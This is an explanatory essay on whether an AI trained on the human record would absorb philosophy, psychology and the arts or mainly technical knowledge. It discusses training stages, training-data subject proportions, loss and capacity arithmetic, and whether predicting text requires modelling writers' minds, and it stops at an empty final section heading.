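# Whether a self-learning AI would absorb philosophy, psychology and the arts, or only technical knowledge

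## What the question asks, and how AI systems learn

Most present-day artificial intelligence comes from machine learning. Developers give a program examples or a score to raise, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its results improve, so developers don't have to write rules for each task. They draw training data from the human record, which is the texts, images, music and other works that people have left. Much of this learning needs no human teacher. One might guess that an AI teaching itself would keep only the technical part of the record, because physics, mathematics and code help a system get things done and anyone can check whether it got them right, while the works of Kant, Freud and Bach seem to offer neither advantage.

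That may be true of some systems but not others, and it is hard to tell while "absorb" and "self-learning" each have several quite different meanings.

### What "absorb" can mean

Absorbing a subject can mean knowing it, acquiring a spontaneous interest in it, or taking on values. Here, a system knows a subject if it can make predictions, answer questions or produce work in it when asked. It has a spontaneous interest if it measurably tends to turn to the subject when no task calls for it, whether or not it feels anything. Values are stable dispositions that guide what the system chooses and recommends.

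An AI system can know a lot about an art without that knowledge affecting what it does when nobody asks for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a model that learns from enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry in English to recognise new poems in that style and write more of them. Imagine that a parcel company uses such a model, with a thorough knowledge of Wordsworth, to answer complaints. The model writes an ode if a customer asks for one, but when nobody sets a topic, it always writes about delivery routes. When a manager asks whether to build the new depot on a meadow or on a disused car park, it gives the same advice as a system trained on no poetry at all.

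Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer from several contradictory moral perspectives without having a stable standpoint of their own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "LLM pluralism". For example, a good model can give both a Kantian and a utilitarian verdict on a white lie. This demonstrates knowledge of moral philosophy, but it doesn't show which verdict, if either, would guide the model's own recommendations.

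In people too, interest in a task can differ from ability at it. Psychologists commonly measure interest by giving participants free time and recording what they do with it. *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive* reports how much of their free time 43 people spent on a type of word puzzle. About half spent an average of 90% of it on the puzzles, and the rest about 11%. The two groups had done equally well when they were assigned the puzzles, so a test of skill would not have shown who would choose to keep doing them.

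The method only partly carries over to machines. Experimenters who use it typically leave participants alone and let them believe that nobody is watching, as in *Intrinsic motivation in virtual assistant interaction for fostering spontaneous interactions*. A language model has no such idle time. It computes only when it receives input, so even a session "without a task" begins with input from a person or a program. The measure is indirect in people too. *On what motivates us*, a review of research on motivation, points out that nobody can observe intrinsic motivation itself, only behaviour and self-report. For an AI system, the definition above covers only behaviour.

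### What "self-learning" can mean

A system can teach itself by predicting human text. Developers show the model part of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The passage contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The usual measure of error is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives an error of one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives three. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower that average.

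A text predictor's developers choose the texts it learns from, and an error in predicting a token of Kant counts toward the average error in the same way as an error in predicting a token of Python. If the model learns less of Kant, the reason must be how much Kant the developers included, how hard he is to predict, or what they did to the model after this training.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system tries out actions, which for a language model means writing answers, and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a program passes its tests. The second kind is called a verifiable reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers preferred verifiable rewards because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous check, so they did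 not need to train a second model to estimate the quality of answers, whose errors could have obscured the signal. No program can check a sonata or an essay on free will this way. The guess about Kant and Bach is most plausible for training with verifiable rewards, because it favours work that is easy to check.

Self-play relies least on people, because the system generates its own games or problems and learns from the outcomes, without human examples. The best-known case is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and its own matches. Such a system initially absorbs nothing from the human record, because its training contains none of it. It is still unclear whether a much more capable system of this sort would choose to learn about human culture if later given access, and that depends on whether intelligence brings curiosity with it.

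In practice these methods overlap. Developers who train language models with verifiable rewards usually start from a model that has learned to predict trillions of tokens of text. A "reward-trained" assistant is therefore a text predictor that has been trained further on rewards, and only a system that learned from rewards or self-play alone would fully test the guess.

### From raw text to an assistant

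The order of these training stages matters because each one affects a different part of what a model can absorb. For the most capable commercial models, the training is hard to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but gives no proportions. Companies usually withhold such details, as *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) notes, though a few projects release everything, including their data and training code.

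One of these is Apertus, a family of models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the latest version from start to finish. That version comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The first generation of Apertus learned to predict 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, after the developers removed personal information and the pages of site owners who had opted out. For version 1.5, they continued pretraining with another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, adding images and audio to the text. They left a random subset of tokens out of the error measure so that the model would not memorise passages word for word.

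The data mixture is the proportion of each kind of text used in training, and developers adjust it as they go. Through most of Apertus's continued pretraining, two large collections of filtered web pages made up 68% of the text-only material, and collections devoted to mathematics and code made up 15%. In a later phase, for which the developers chose data they considered higher-quality and reasoning-heavy, mathematics and code rose to 41% and the two web collections fell to 35%. The list of collections has separate entries for law but none for philosophy, fiction or music, so whatever the model learned about those subjects had to come mainly from general web pages and documents.

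What pretraining leaves behind is a base model. It continues text, and that is all it does reliably: given a question, it may produce an answer, or four more questions in the manner of an exam paper. Most of its knowledge is nonetheless in place by then. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, a similarly open report from an Abu Dhabi university, say outright that pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. (About 10 trillion of the tokens they used came from other models' output, so part of the human record reached K2-Horizon at second hand.)

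Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. For Apertus, it began with supervised fine-tuning, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers users. The model trained on about 3.7 million written conversations, along with image and speech material. It again learned by prediction, but predicted only the assistant's side of each exchange. The conversations covered following instructions, mathematics, code, chat in many languages and refusing dangerous requests. Roughly 250,000 of them referred to the model's identity.

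The next stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on 349,300 prompts. These included 100,000 mathematics problems, 80,000 instructions with constraints that a program could check, and about 37,000 programming tasks, for which the model received a reward only if its code passed every test. The rest included puzzles in twelve languages, tables, pictures, 3,500 riddles and 1,600 multiple-choice questions from law exams.

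The developers then moved from training for correct answers to training for good ones. The smaller model wrote twelve replies to each of some 240,000 prompts, another language model scored them for helpfulness, and training made the best reply more likely and the worst less likely. In a final stage, a judge model received each reply with the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles, and wrote a criticism of the reply. Xu and colleagues computed how the model's probabilities for its own reply changed when it was shown the criticism, then trained it to give those changed probabilities without the criticism. This stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours. The developers released the larger model without this stage because it had hurt the model's mathematical performance in early trials, a problem they later traced to a configuration error.

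Anthropic likewise describes post-training as the stage that brings a model's behaviour into line with a written document, which it calls a constitution. A released assistant that recommends honesty might therefore have learned this from the moral philosophy and novels in its pretraining data, from a judge's scores, or from a constitution, and it is impossible to tell which from its answers alone.

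### Technical and non-technical subjects

The guess also depends on how we divide the subjects a machine would keep from those it would drop. The usual division puts mathematics, natural science, engineering and code on the technical side, and philosophy, literature, history and the arts on the other. This division is usable, but the two sides overlap in nearly every subject.

Psychology is partly technical and partly closer to the arts. The free-time experiment above combined timed behaviour with measurements of neural responses, and its results are averages and significance tests. Freud's case histories are also psychology, but they read more like novellas. A model could do well on an exam in the first kind of psychology and very badly at the second, so a single "psychology" score needs to be broken down by kind before it can be used as evidence.

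Philosophy and mathematics departments both teach logic, often from the same theorems, and Kant published a theory of how the solar system formed. Music involves arithmetic. Going up a perfect fifth multiplies a note's frequency by 3/2, and going up an octave doubles it. On a keyboard, twelve fifths reach the same key as seven octaves, but (3/2)¹² is about 129.7 and 2⁷ is 128, so anyone who tunes one has to adjust some intervals to absorb the difference. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, which has preludes and fugues in all 24 keys, depends on a tuning that does this while keeping every key pleasant to hear.

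Technical training data can also contain human conversation. The K2 Team built part of their training data from software changes on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept the developers' discussions, in which people explain themselves and object to each other's work. A model that learned to predict only such material would still be learning to predict what people say to each other.

Some non-technical questions also have answers that a program can check. The Apertus reward stage, for example, includes riddles and law questions, which are neither natural science nor code. Reward training can cover whatever a machine can mark, including the parts of a humanities subject that are tested by multiple-choice examinations.

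### What each kind of evidence can show

Measurements of training texts show how much philosophy or music criticism a text predictor could have learned from, but not how much it learned. They also provide little evidence about its interests or values.

Theoretical arguments can address any sense of "absorb" and any kind of system, including self-play systems far more advanced than any that exist, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their premises. One argument concerns what a system must work out about people to predict their writing. Another concerns whether an intelligent agent would find human culture worth studying.

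Controlled training experiments provide the best evidence about causes. Researchers train two models that differ in one ingredient, such as the share of code in the training data or the kind of reward, and compare the results. They can test the models' knowledge with an exam and study their values by recording what they choose or recommend. Because training is expensive, these models are usually small, so applying the results to the largest systems requires inference.

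Tests of released models measure knowledge at full scale, but mostly in assistants that have been through every stage described above, and they rarely show which stage was responsible. They are weaker at measuring values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recounts what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Answers that stay consistent when the wording changes, or choices that require giving something up for the value, are better evidence of commitment than a well-written paragraph on duty.

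Researchers can study spontaneous interest as psychologists do, by giving a model no task, or a free choice of tasks, and recording what it does. If an assistant keeps drifting towards philosophy, the cause could be the human writing it learned from, a persona that its developers trained into it, or the few words that opened the session. Separating these causes requires comparing base models with assistants, and sessions that open in different ways.

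## What the texts used for training contain

A text predictor can learn only from the texts its developers give it, so it matters how much philosophy, psychology, literature and art those texts contain. The measurements in this section apply to systems that start by predicting human writing, including assistants that developers later train on rewards, but not to systems that learn only from self-play.

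### Subjects on the web

Most open collections of training text start from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages gathered over 18 years. The pages have no subject labels, and there are too many for people to sort, so researchers use language models to classify them.

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, labelled 23.6 billion pages, about 24 trillion tokens, by subject. They used the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System with ten main classes. Philosophy and psychology share class 1. Science is class 5, technology 6, arts and recreation 7, literature 8, and history and geography 9. Each class has two further levels, so a page on algebra gets 5 for science, 51 for mathematics and 512 for algebra. A large language model labelled about 100 million pages, and a much smaller one, trained to copy those labels,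 labelled the rest in about a week on 512 processors.

The paper doesn't report the share of each class, but it does report that mathematics accounts for about 0.5% of pages, and computer science and software for about 7.5%. Its only count by main class is for a test set of 871 pages, which the team deliberately filled with technical material. That set has 156 pages on philosophy and psychology and 4 on literature, but these counts don't show how common the subjects are on the web. The labels are public, so anyone with enough storage could count the pages in each class.

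The boundaries between subjects are also partly a matter of convention. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 pages by subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and educational level. Each agreed more with the language models than with the other people who labelled the same pages. Small differences between subjects' shares therefore mean little.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts a cleaned sample of Common Crawl, containing 200 billion tokens, into 24 topics defined for the study. The largest are entertainment (8.1%), politics (7.9%), business (7.5%) and sport (7.3%). Literature (4.9%), art and design (2.4%) and history (2.3%) total 9.6%. Science and technology, which includes mathematics and engineering, has 4.1%, and software development has about 2.2%. So before anyone selects from it, the web has more text on the humanities than on technical subjects,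 and much more on other topics than on either.

The "Literature" topic includes philosophy, linguistics and literary criticism, but Wettig and colleagues classified fiction by its subject, so an excerpt from a novel about a first date counts as social life. Psychology has no topic of its own, and mental health falls under health. When they sorted the same pages by format, poems, stories and song lyrics made up less than 3% of the text, while personal blogs made up almost 23% and comment sections 8%. Much of what the web contains about how people think and feel is probably in those blogs and comments, which a count of psychology pages would leave out.

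### The web beside a library

A research library has very different proportions. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) classified by subject 93% of the 1,075,899 volumes from Harvard Library's part in the Google Books project. The rest had too little catalogue information. Language and literature make up 23.8% of the whole collection, law 12.9%, and philosophy, psychology and religion (a single class) 11.6%. Science makes up 11.2%, fine arts 2.2%, technology 1.7% and music 1.3%. A small model assigned these classes from catalogue entries, not the text of the books. Its classes matched the existing ones for 97.8% of 1,000 test volumes, but no librarian has checked the results volume by volume.

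The contrast is partly due to the age of the books. About 60% of the volumes date from between 1820 and 1920, when nobody was writing about software, and a collection of recent books would surely include more about technology.

A collection with a larger share of literature may also contain less of it. The text that Cargnelutti and colleagues released is 242 billion tokens, about a hundredth of Essential-Web. If literature made up 4.9% of Essential-Web, as it does of the smaller web sample, that would be roughly 1.2 trillion tokens, about twenty times as much as Harvard's language and literature volumes. However, much of that web text is presumably reviews, study guides and arguments about books, while Harvard's collection contains the books themselves.

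Copyright limits which books a developer can use openly. Cargnelutti and colleagues released only the 983,004 volumes that HathiTrust, a shared digital library, lists as being in the public domain, and almost all of the collection is historical. This probably affects philosophy and literature more than mathematics. A theorem from 1971 loses nothing when a web page restates it, but a summary of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, published the same year, loses some of the argument, and a summary of a novel loses nearly everything. A model trained on the open web and public-domain books would therefore learn from Kant's and Dickens's own works, but would learn about many of their modern successors mainly from what other people wrote about them.

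Text also leaves out much of art and music. Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, went back to the same scanned pages and extracted 22.6 million illustrations, charts, pieces of printed music and other visual elements that the text release had omitted. Their program found 5,260 in a single volume, a reference work on Greek and Roman statuary, and a model trained only on the text would have received none of them.

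### How selection changes the proportions

Developers rarely train on a raw web crawl. Hojel and colleagues started with 248.4 billion pages and kept fewer than a tenth. Removing duplicates left 70.5 billion, restricting the set to English left about half of those, and basic quality tests reduced the total to 23.6 billion.

Even these basic tests don't apply equally to every subject. A page that a classifier identifies as mathematics or code skips several of them, including the test for English and a limit on obscene words. The tests could therefore keep a page of equations with German commentary but would remove a page of Kant in German.

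More selective filters score every page and keep only the best. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection, a language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a smaller model learned to copy its ratings. The filter for another collection, DCLM, looks for pages that resemble a reference set consisting mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues applied both filters to their 200-billion-token sample, keeping the top 29 billion tokens each time. These are the shares of selected topics, in per cent, as Wettig and colleagues measured them:

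| Topic | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature, including philosophy | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| History | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Art and design | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Software development | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sport and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

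The "educational" filter raised the combined share of literature, history and art from 9.6% to 17.2%, mainly because of history, while entertainment and sport nearly disappeared. Science and software rose faster, from 6.3% to 19.4%, and overtook the humanities. The DCLM filter had a similar but weaker effect, and it kept far more entertainment, games and creative writing.

Those are shares of a much smaller total. By a calculation from the same figures, the FineWeb-Edu filter kept more than half of the text on science and on history, but only about a sixth of the text on literature and a seventh of that on art.

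Tuning the mixture for test scores is harsher on the humanities. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two standard tests. One of these was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and the other was HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In the predicted mixture, science and technology rose from 4.1% to 25.5%, while literature fell from 4.9% to 1.3% and art from 2.4% to 1.0%. History rose to 4.1%. When they tuned for MMLU alone, science rose to 6.4 times its original share, just under the limit of 6.5 that they had set so as not to run out of pages. MMLU has questions on philosophy, and the procedure still cut the topic that contains it by more than two thirds. (How much such changes affect what a model knows is a matter for experiments, which a later section describes.)

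Developers also add separate technical collections. Hojel and colleagues used their subject labels to build four, covering mathematics, code, medicine, and science and engineering generally. The general science and engineering collection contains 1.7 trillion tokens. They explain that these subjects are important for reasoning and for scores on standard tests. They didn't build a philosophy collection, though they could have done so just as easily with the same labels.

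### One open model, from crawl to final mixture

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, document a model with 3 billion weights that trained on 8 trillion tokens, and they list every source. For general text they used a single one, Nemotron-CC, a filtered selection of 4.28 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. To this they added code, science and sets of questions with answers, in proportions that changed over four phases:

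| Phase | Tokens | General web text | Science and mathematics | Code | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 trillion | 68% | 22% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 trillion | 55% | 33% | 12% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 1 trillion | 19% | 9% | 3% | 70% |
| All | 8 trillion | 52% | 24% | 12% | 12% |

Judging by the sets that name their subject, the questions and answers are also largely technical. One family of these sets contains 138 billion tokens of mathematics, 21 billion of code and 12 billion of general material.

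Qin and colleagues don't divide the general web text by subject, so the share of the humanities has to be estimated. If literature, history and art make up between 9.6% of it (their share of the web sample before filtering) and 17.2% (their share after the FineWeb-Edu filter), they would account for 5% to 9% of all the training text, but only 1% to 2% in the third phase. This is a rough guess, because Nemotron-CC's makers used their own filters. Even the low figure comes to about 400 billion tokens, which is more text than the whole Harvard release.

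Science and the humanities differ in the kind of text as well as the amount. The science sources include a 251-billion-token collection of books, which is larger than the Harvard release, and 215 billion tokens of research papers. The humanities have no book collection of their own, so their text comes from the web pages.

Language models also wrote or expanded about two fifths of the text in the science sources. Most of this is research papers that a model rewrote to spell out steps and background the originals left unstated. A model could expand a dense chapter of Hegel in the same way, but it would be harder to tell whether the added steps were the right ones.

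The training data for Apertus, the Swiss model described earlier, also shifted towards mathematics and code late in pretraining. For both models, the developers chose to increase the technical share before the model had learned anything that could count as a preference.

### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for this kind of calculation. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documents for 41 releases from 17 families of language models against 24 criteria from an established transparency index. ChatGPT made a first pass, and both authors verified every score. Of the 41 releases, 37 met the criterion for reporting how much data the developers used, but only three met the one for reporting how the data divides into domains.

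All three belong to the 14 projects that also release substantial training code and data. None of the 27 "open-weight" releases, whose developers publish the finished model but little of what went into it, met the domain criterion. Some may have given a partial breakdown, but the scoring was all or nothing, so this got no credit. Newer releases are not reliably more open. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the total score fell in 11 and rose in six. For example, the report on Meta's first Llama model named its data sources and gave the proportion of each, but the later Llama reports have no equivalent.

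Even a list of domains may not answer the question. Qin and colleagues give exact figures for categories like "web", "code" and "mathematics", but these don't show how much philosophy the training data contains. They did release their data, though, so someone else could run a subject classifier over it to find out.

Nobody outside the companies can examine the full training text of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which Islam and Zaman's sample does not include. Outsiders can't tell whether philosophy makes up 0.5% or 5% of that text, how many modern novels it contains, or whether the humanities' share has shrunk as companies added code and machine-written problems. If one of these models does well in an ethics exam, we can't say how much text on ethics it had to be trained on to do so.

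## What a system must learn in order to predict human writing

Companies keep their training texts private, but the mathematics of training is public. It shows why a model trained to predict text on a mixture of subjects can't easily learn only the technical ones. This applies to pretraining on human text, but not to systems that learn only from self-play. The reward training that often follows pretraining also works differently.

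### The loss as a sum over subjects

Pretraining lowers the model's average prediction error in bits per token, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss. When the text comes from several subjects, the loss is a weighted sum:

L = h₁L₁ + h₂L₂ + … + hₖLₖ

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) defines the training loss of a mixed corpus as the average of the model's losses on each subject, weighted by that subject's share of the tokens. A subject therefore affects the total only through how much of it there is and how badly the model predicts it, regardless of whether it is useful or whether anyone can check its claims.

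The table applies the formula to an imaginary corpus with invented shares and losses. Real corpora differ, as the measurements in the previous section show.

| Subject | Share of tokens | Average loss (bits per token) | Contribution to total loss | Value of a 0.1-bit improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday prose | 50% | 3.0 | 1.500 | 0.050 |
| Code and mathematics | 25% | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
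| Natural science and engineering | 10% | 2.5 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| Literature, history and the arts | 10% | 3.5 | 0.350 | 0.010 |
| Philosophy and psychology | 5% | 3.0 | 0.150 | 0.005 |
| Whole corpus | 100% | 2.625 | 2.625 | |

An improvement of 0.1 bits per token on code and mathematics lowers the total loss five times as much as the same improvement on philosophy and psychology, because there is five times as much text. The same improvement on everyday prose lowers it twice as much as on code, so if this corpus favours any kind of writing, it favours everyday prose, such as people's accounts of their holidays.

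Cutting the loss on code and mathematics by a tenth lowers the overall loss by 0.0375 bits. The same percentage cut on literature, history and the arts lowers it by nearly as much, 0.035 bits. There is much less text on these subjects, but it is harder to predict, so the cut saves more bits per token.

A model that learned nothing specific to philosophy and psychology would predict writing in those fields less accurately. If its loss there were 4 bits instead of 3, its total loss would rise by 0.05 bits, the same increase that a 0.1-bit higher loss on everyday prose would cause. That increase is small, but there is no reason to accept it unless the model needs the capacity for something else.

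### Where limited capacity goes

A language model has limited room to store its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of published estimates at 2 to 4 bits. At 3.6 bits, the first version of the smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion weights, could store about 29 billion bits. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 520 tokens. The model can't store all of this text, so it has to learn patterns that help predict many passages.

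*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a method of adding numbers, and that a model learns the most useful pieces first. Several later papers build on this account. A piece is useful if it lowers the loss over the whole corpus, which depends largely on how often it helps. Suppose the k-th most useful piece helps with a fraction of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first n pieces then has a loss that exceeds the achievable minimum by an amount proportional to n^−α. If each piece takes up C weights, a model with N weights has room for about N/C pieces.

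In the imaginary corpus, let every skill take the same room. In each subject, let the most useful skill save 0.36 bits per token of that subject, and the k-th most useful save 0.36/k². Multiplying by the subject's share gives the effect on the total. The top skill in everyday prose is worth 0.18 bits, the top skill in code and mathematics 0.09, and the top skill in philosophy and psychology 0.018. If training always takes the most valuable skill left, models of two sizes end up with these:

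| Subject | Skills learned, with room for 7 | Skills learned, with room for 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday prose | 3 | 6 |
| Code and mathematics | 2 | 4 |
| Natural science and engineering | 1 | 2 |
| Literature, history and the arts | 1 | 2 |
| Philosophy and psychology | 0 | 2 |

The smaller model learns no philosophy or psychology. With one more slot, it would learn the top skill in those subjects, which is worth 0.018 bits, compared with 0.010 for a third skill in code and mathematics. If the developers cut the share of philosophy and psychology from 5% to 1% and gave the difference to code, the top skill in philosophy and psychology would drop from eighth place to nineteenth.

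A model can fail to learn rare material. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare learning to packing a knapsack, in which each unit of capacity goes where it lowers the loss most. In their theory, which they also tested by experiment, an ideal learner does not learn a fact at all if it appears less often than a threshold proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Here M is the model's capacity and α describes how quickly the loss on the rest of the text falls as models grow. They measured α at about 0.28 for one collection of web text, so a model with ten times the capacity should learn facts about nineteen times rarer.

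This threshold applies to each fact separately, whatever its subject. A small model will retain facts about Plato but may lose those about Leibniz's minor followers, and it will lose the least-used functions of an old programming library for the same reason.

Tests of released models suggest that a model's size can make up for a scarcity of published work on a topic. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, which ranged from some with fewer than 50 published works to others with millions, and checked more than 8,900 answers. In 16 of the models, size and the number of works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Ten times as many works raised the accuracy score by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the Llama family ten times as many weights raised it by about 0.22. Recalling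 an exact reference is a severe test, though, because a model might describe an obscure argument correctly and still get the journal wrong.

Limited capacity affects whole subjects less severely than single facts, partly because subjects overlap. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, assume that all subjects need the same basic skills, such as grammar, logic and simple arithmetic, and that only their specialised skills compete for capacity. On that assumption, training on text unrelated to Kant would give a model much of what it needs to predict the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

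Their formula can also be used to estimate each subject's share of the specialised capacity. Suppose subjects differ only in their amount of text, h, and a subject's remaining loss is proportional to x^−b after the model has learned x of its skills. Each subject's capacity is then proportional to h^(1/(1+b)). The invented savings above correspond to b = 1, which would give philosophy and psychology about 11% of the capacity for 5% of the text. That is too high, because returns diminish more slowly in real models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.08, which would give a share of 6%, and Gu and colleagues measured 0.28, which would give 7%.

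Dai and Zheng tested the capacity formula on models with a billion weights, trained on different mixtures of 17 kinds of text. It predicted the losses with an average error of 2.1%, and adding a term for how much text the model had seen from each source reduced the error to 1.5%. The fit supports the idea of competition for capacity, but it doesn't identify any particular skill, philosophical or otherwise.

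### The order in which models learn

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of mixed text and followed its loss on individual tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. On average, the drop came earliest for tokens in books, papers and general web pages, followed by mathematics and reference knowledge, then reasoning and question-answering, and finally code. This is roughly the reverse of the order one might expect if prediction favoured technical material.

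Wang and colleagues attribute the early learning mainly to common words and sentence structure, which are abundant in books, so it doesn't mean that the model understood novels before it could write simple code. The model was late to learn rare tokens and tokens it could predict well only with a long stretch of preceding text. The order of learning also doesn't show how much of the model's capacity each subject finally took up.

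The order in which a model learns skills depends on which skills require others, as well as on how useful each skill is. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked nine models' performance on 91 simple tasks during training. The models learned the tasks in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even though one had trained on code-heavy data and another mainly on natural language. They learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic late, and mostly learned tasks that combined several skills after learning the separate skills. None of the tasks was philosophical, but following a philosophical argument takes grammar, logic and some knowledge of who believes what, so models would presumably learn to do it late as well.

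Developers also have a reason to keep training broad because some skills depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A developer who cared only about code might still get a better model by including other text in the training data.

The idea of a list of separate skills may be wrong. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency only under the simplest training method. In its alternative "domino" model, rare skills are learned sooner. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues predict how loss falls with more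 data without using skills at all. They base the prediction on how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how much extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Without a list of skills, the order of learning in the example would no longer hold, but the weighted sum would, because it follows from the definition of an average.

### Why predicting people means modelling them

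So far, philosophy and psychology have been subjects with their own pages. But a predictor also needs some psychology for text that never mentions the subject. Here is an invented passage, which stops before its last word:

> Marta heard the gate and slid the letter under the lid of the piano. "Any post?" asked her brother. "None," she said. After supper he announced that he would play them some Schubert, and Marta said that she had a

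The next word is "headache". A model that had learned only grammar would spread its probability over a thousand or so nouns, giving a loss of about ten bits on this word. To predict it much better, it helps to infer that the brother doesn't know about the letter, that he will find it if he opens the piano, that Marta wants to prevent this, and that she needs an excuse he will accept. The passage states none of these things. Style matters too, because if Marta were writing text messages, the next word might have been "migraine" or "homework".

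Predicting an argument is easier for a model that has learned the principles behind it. Suppose an essayist says that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer, and then considers a man who borrows money he can't repay. A model can predict the essayist's judgment of the man if it has learned the essayist's principle, but it has to guess if it has learned only the vocabulary. Michaud and colleagues observe that predicting a conversation between two physicists requires a good deal of physics. It also helps to understand the physicists' motives, such as whether one is trying to impress the other.

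*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model trained only on documents, without access to the inner states of the people who wrote them, can infer what sort of writer probably produced a passage, with what beliefs and goals, and use this to predict what comes next. The paper surveys findings that models in 2022 already did this, though unreliably. Andreas calls this modelling communication in a "specific, narrow sense", which is a weaker claim than that the models understand people as a friend would.

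Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. Scientists report what their experiment found, but a predictor has to guess the result. It also predicts a writer better if it knows which mistakes that writer tends to make. On this view, a model gains by knowing how Hegel argues and where he is likely to go wrong.

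Readers disputed Yudkowsky's further claim that predicting human text is "harder than being an actual human". One objected that it is unfair to compare perfect text prediction with ordinary human performance, because people also face tasks they perform imperfectly, such as predicting the signals from their own eyes. Another thought pure text predictors were already only of theoretical interest by 2024, because developers were also using machine-written text and human ratings in training. Neither objection refutes the more modest claim that a system can keep reducing its prediction error by modelling writers better, even beyond human ability. How far a given system gets depends on its capacity, data and training.

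An objective as simple as prediction could produce knowledge of motives. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that knowing a system was trained to predict text tells us little about what develops inside it. Brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, yet people know about more than sense data.

### When shallow cues are enough

A model could predict Marta's headache without using the letter, because "She said that she had a headache" is a stock phrase in fiction. The phrase alone might lead the model to give the word a probability of 1/8, which takes three bits to encode. If following the plot raises the probability to 1/2, the word takes one bit. Knowing the stock phrase has then removed seven of the original ten bits, and modeling Marta's mind has removed only two more.

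Changing the story would show which method a model uses. If Marta had put the letter in the bookcase, she would have no reason to stop the Schubert, and "headache" should become less likely. A model that relies on the phrase would give "headache" the same probability in both versions.

If only one token in a thousand depends on motives in this way, saving two bits on each lowers the average loss by 0.002 bits per token. A model would therefore tend to learn simple cues first, which fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that tokens needing more context are learned later. But a general understanding of motives would help predict emails, court transcripts and restaurant reviews, while learning a stock phrase helps only where that phrase occurs. The need to predict text is therefore a reason to expect larger models to learn about minds, but it doesn't show that any particular model has done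 so.

### What prediction leaves out

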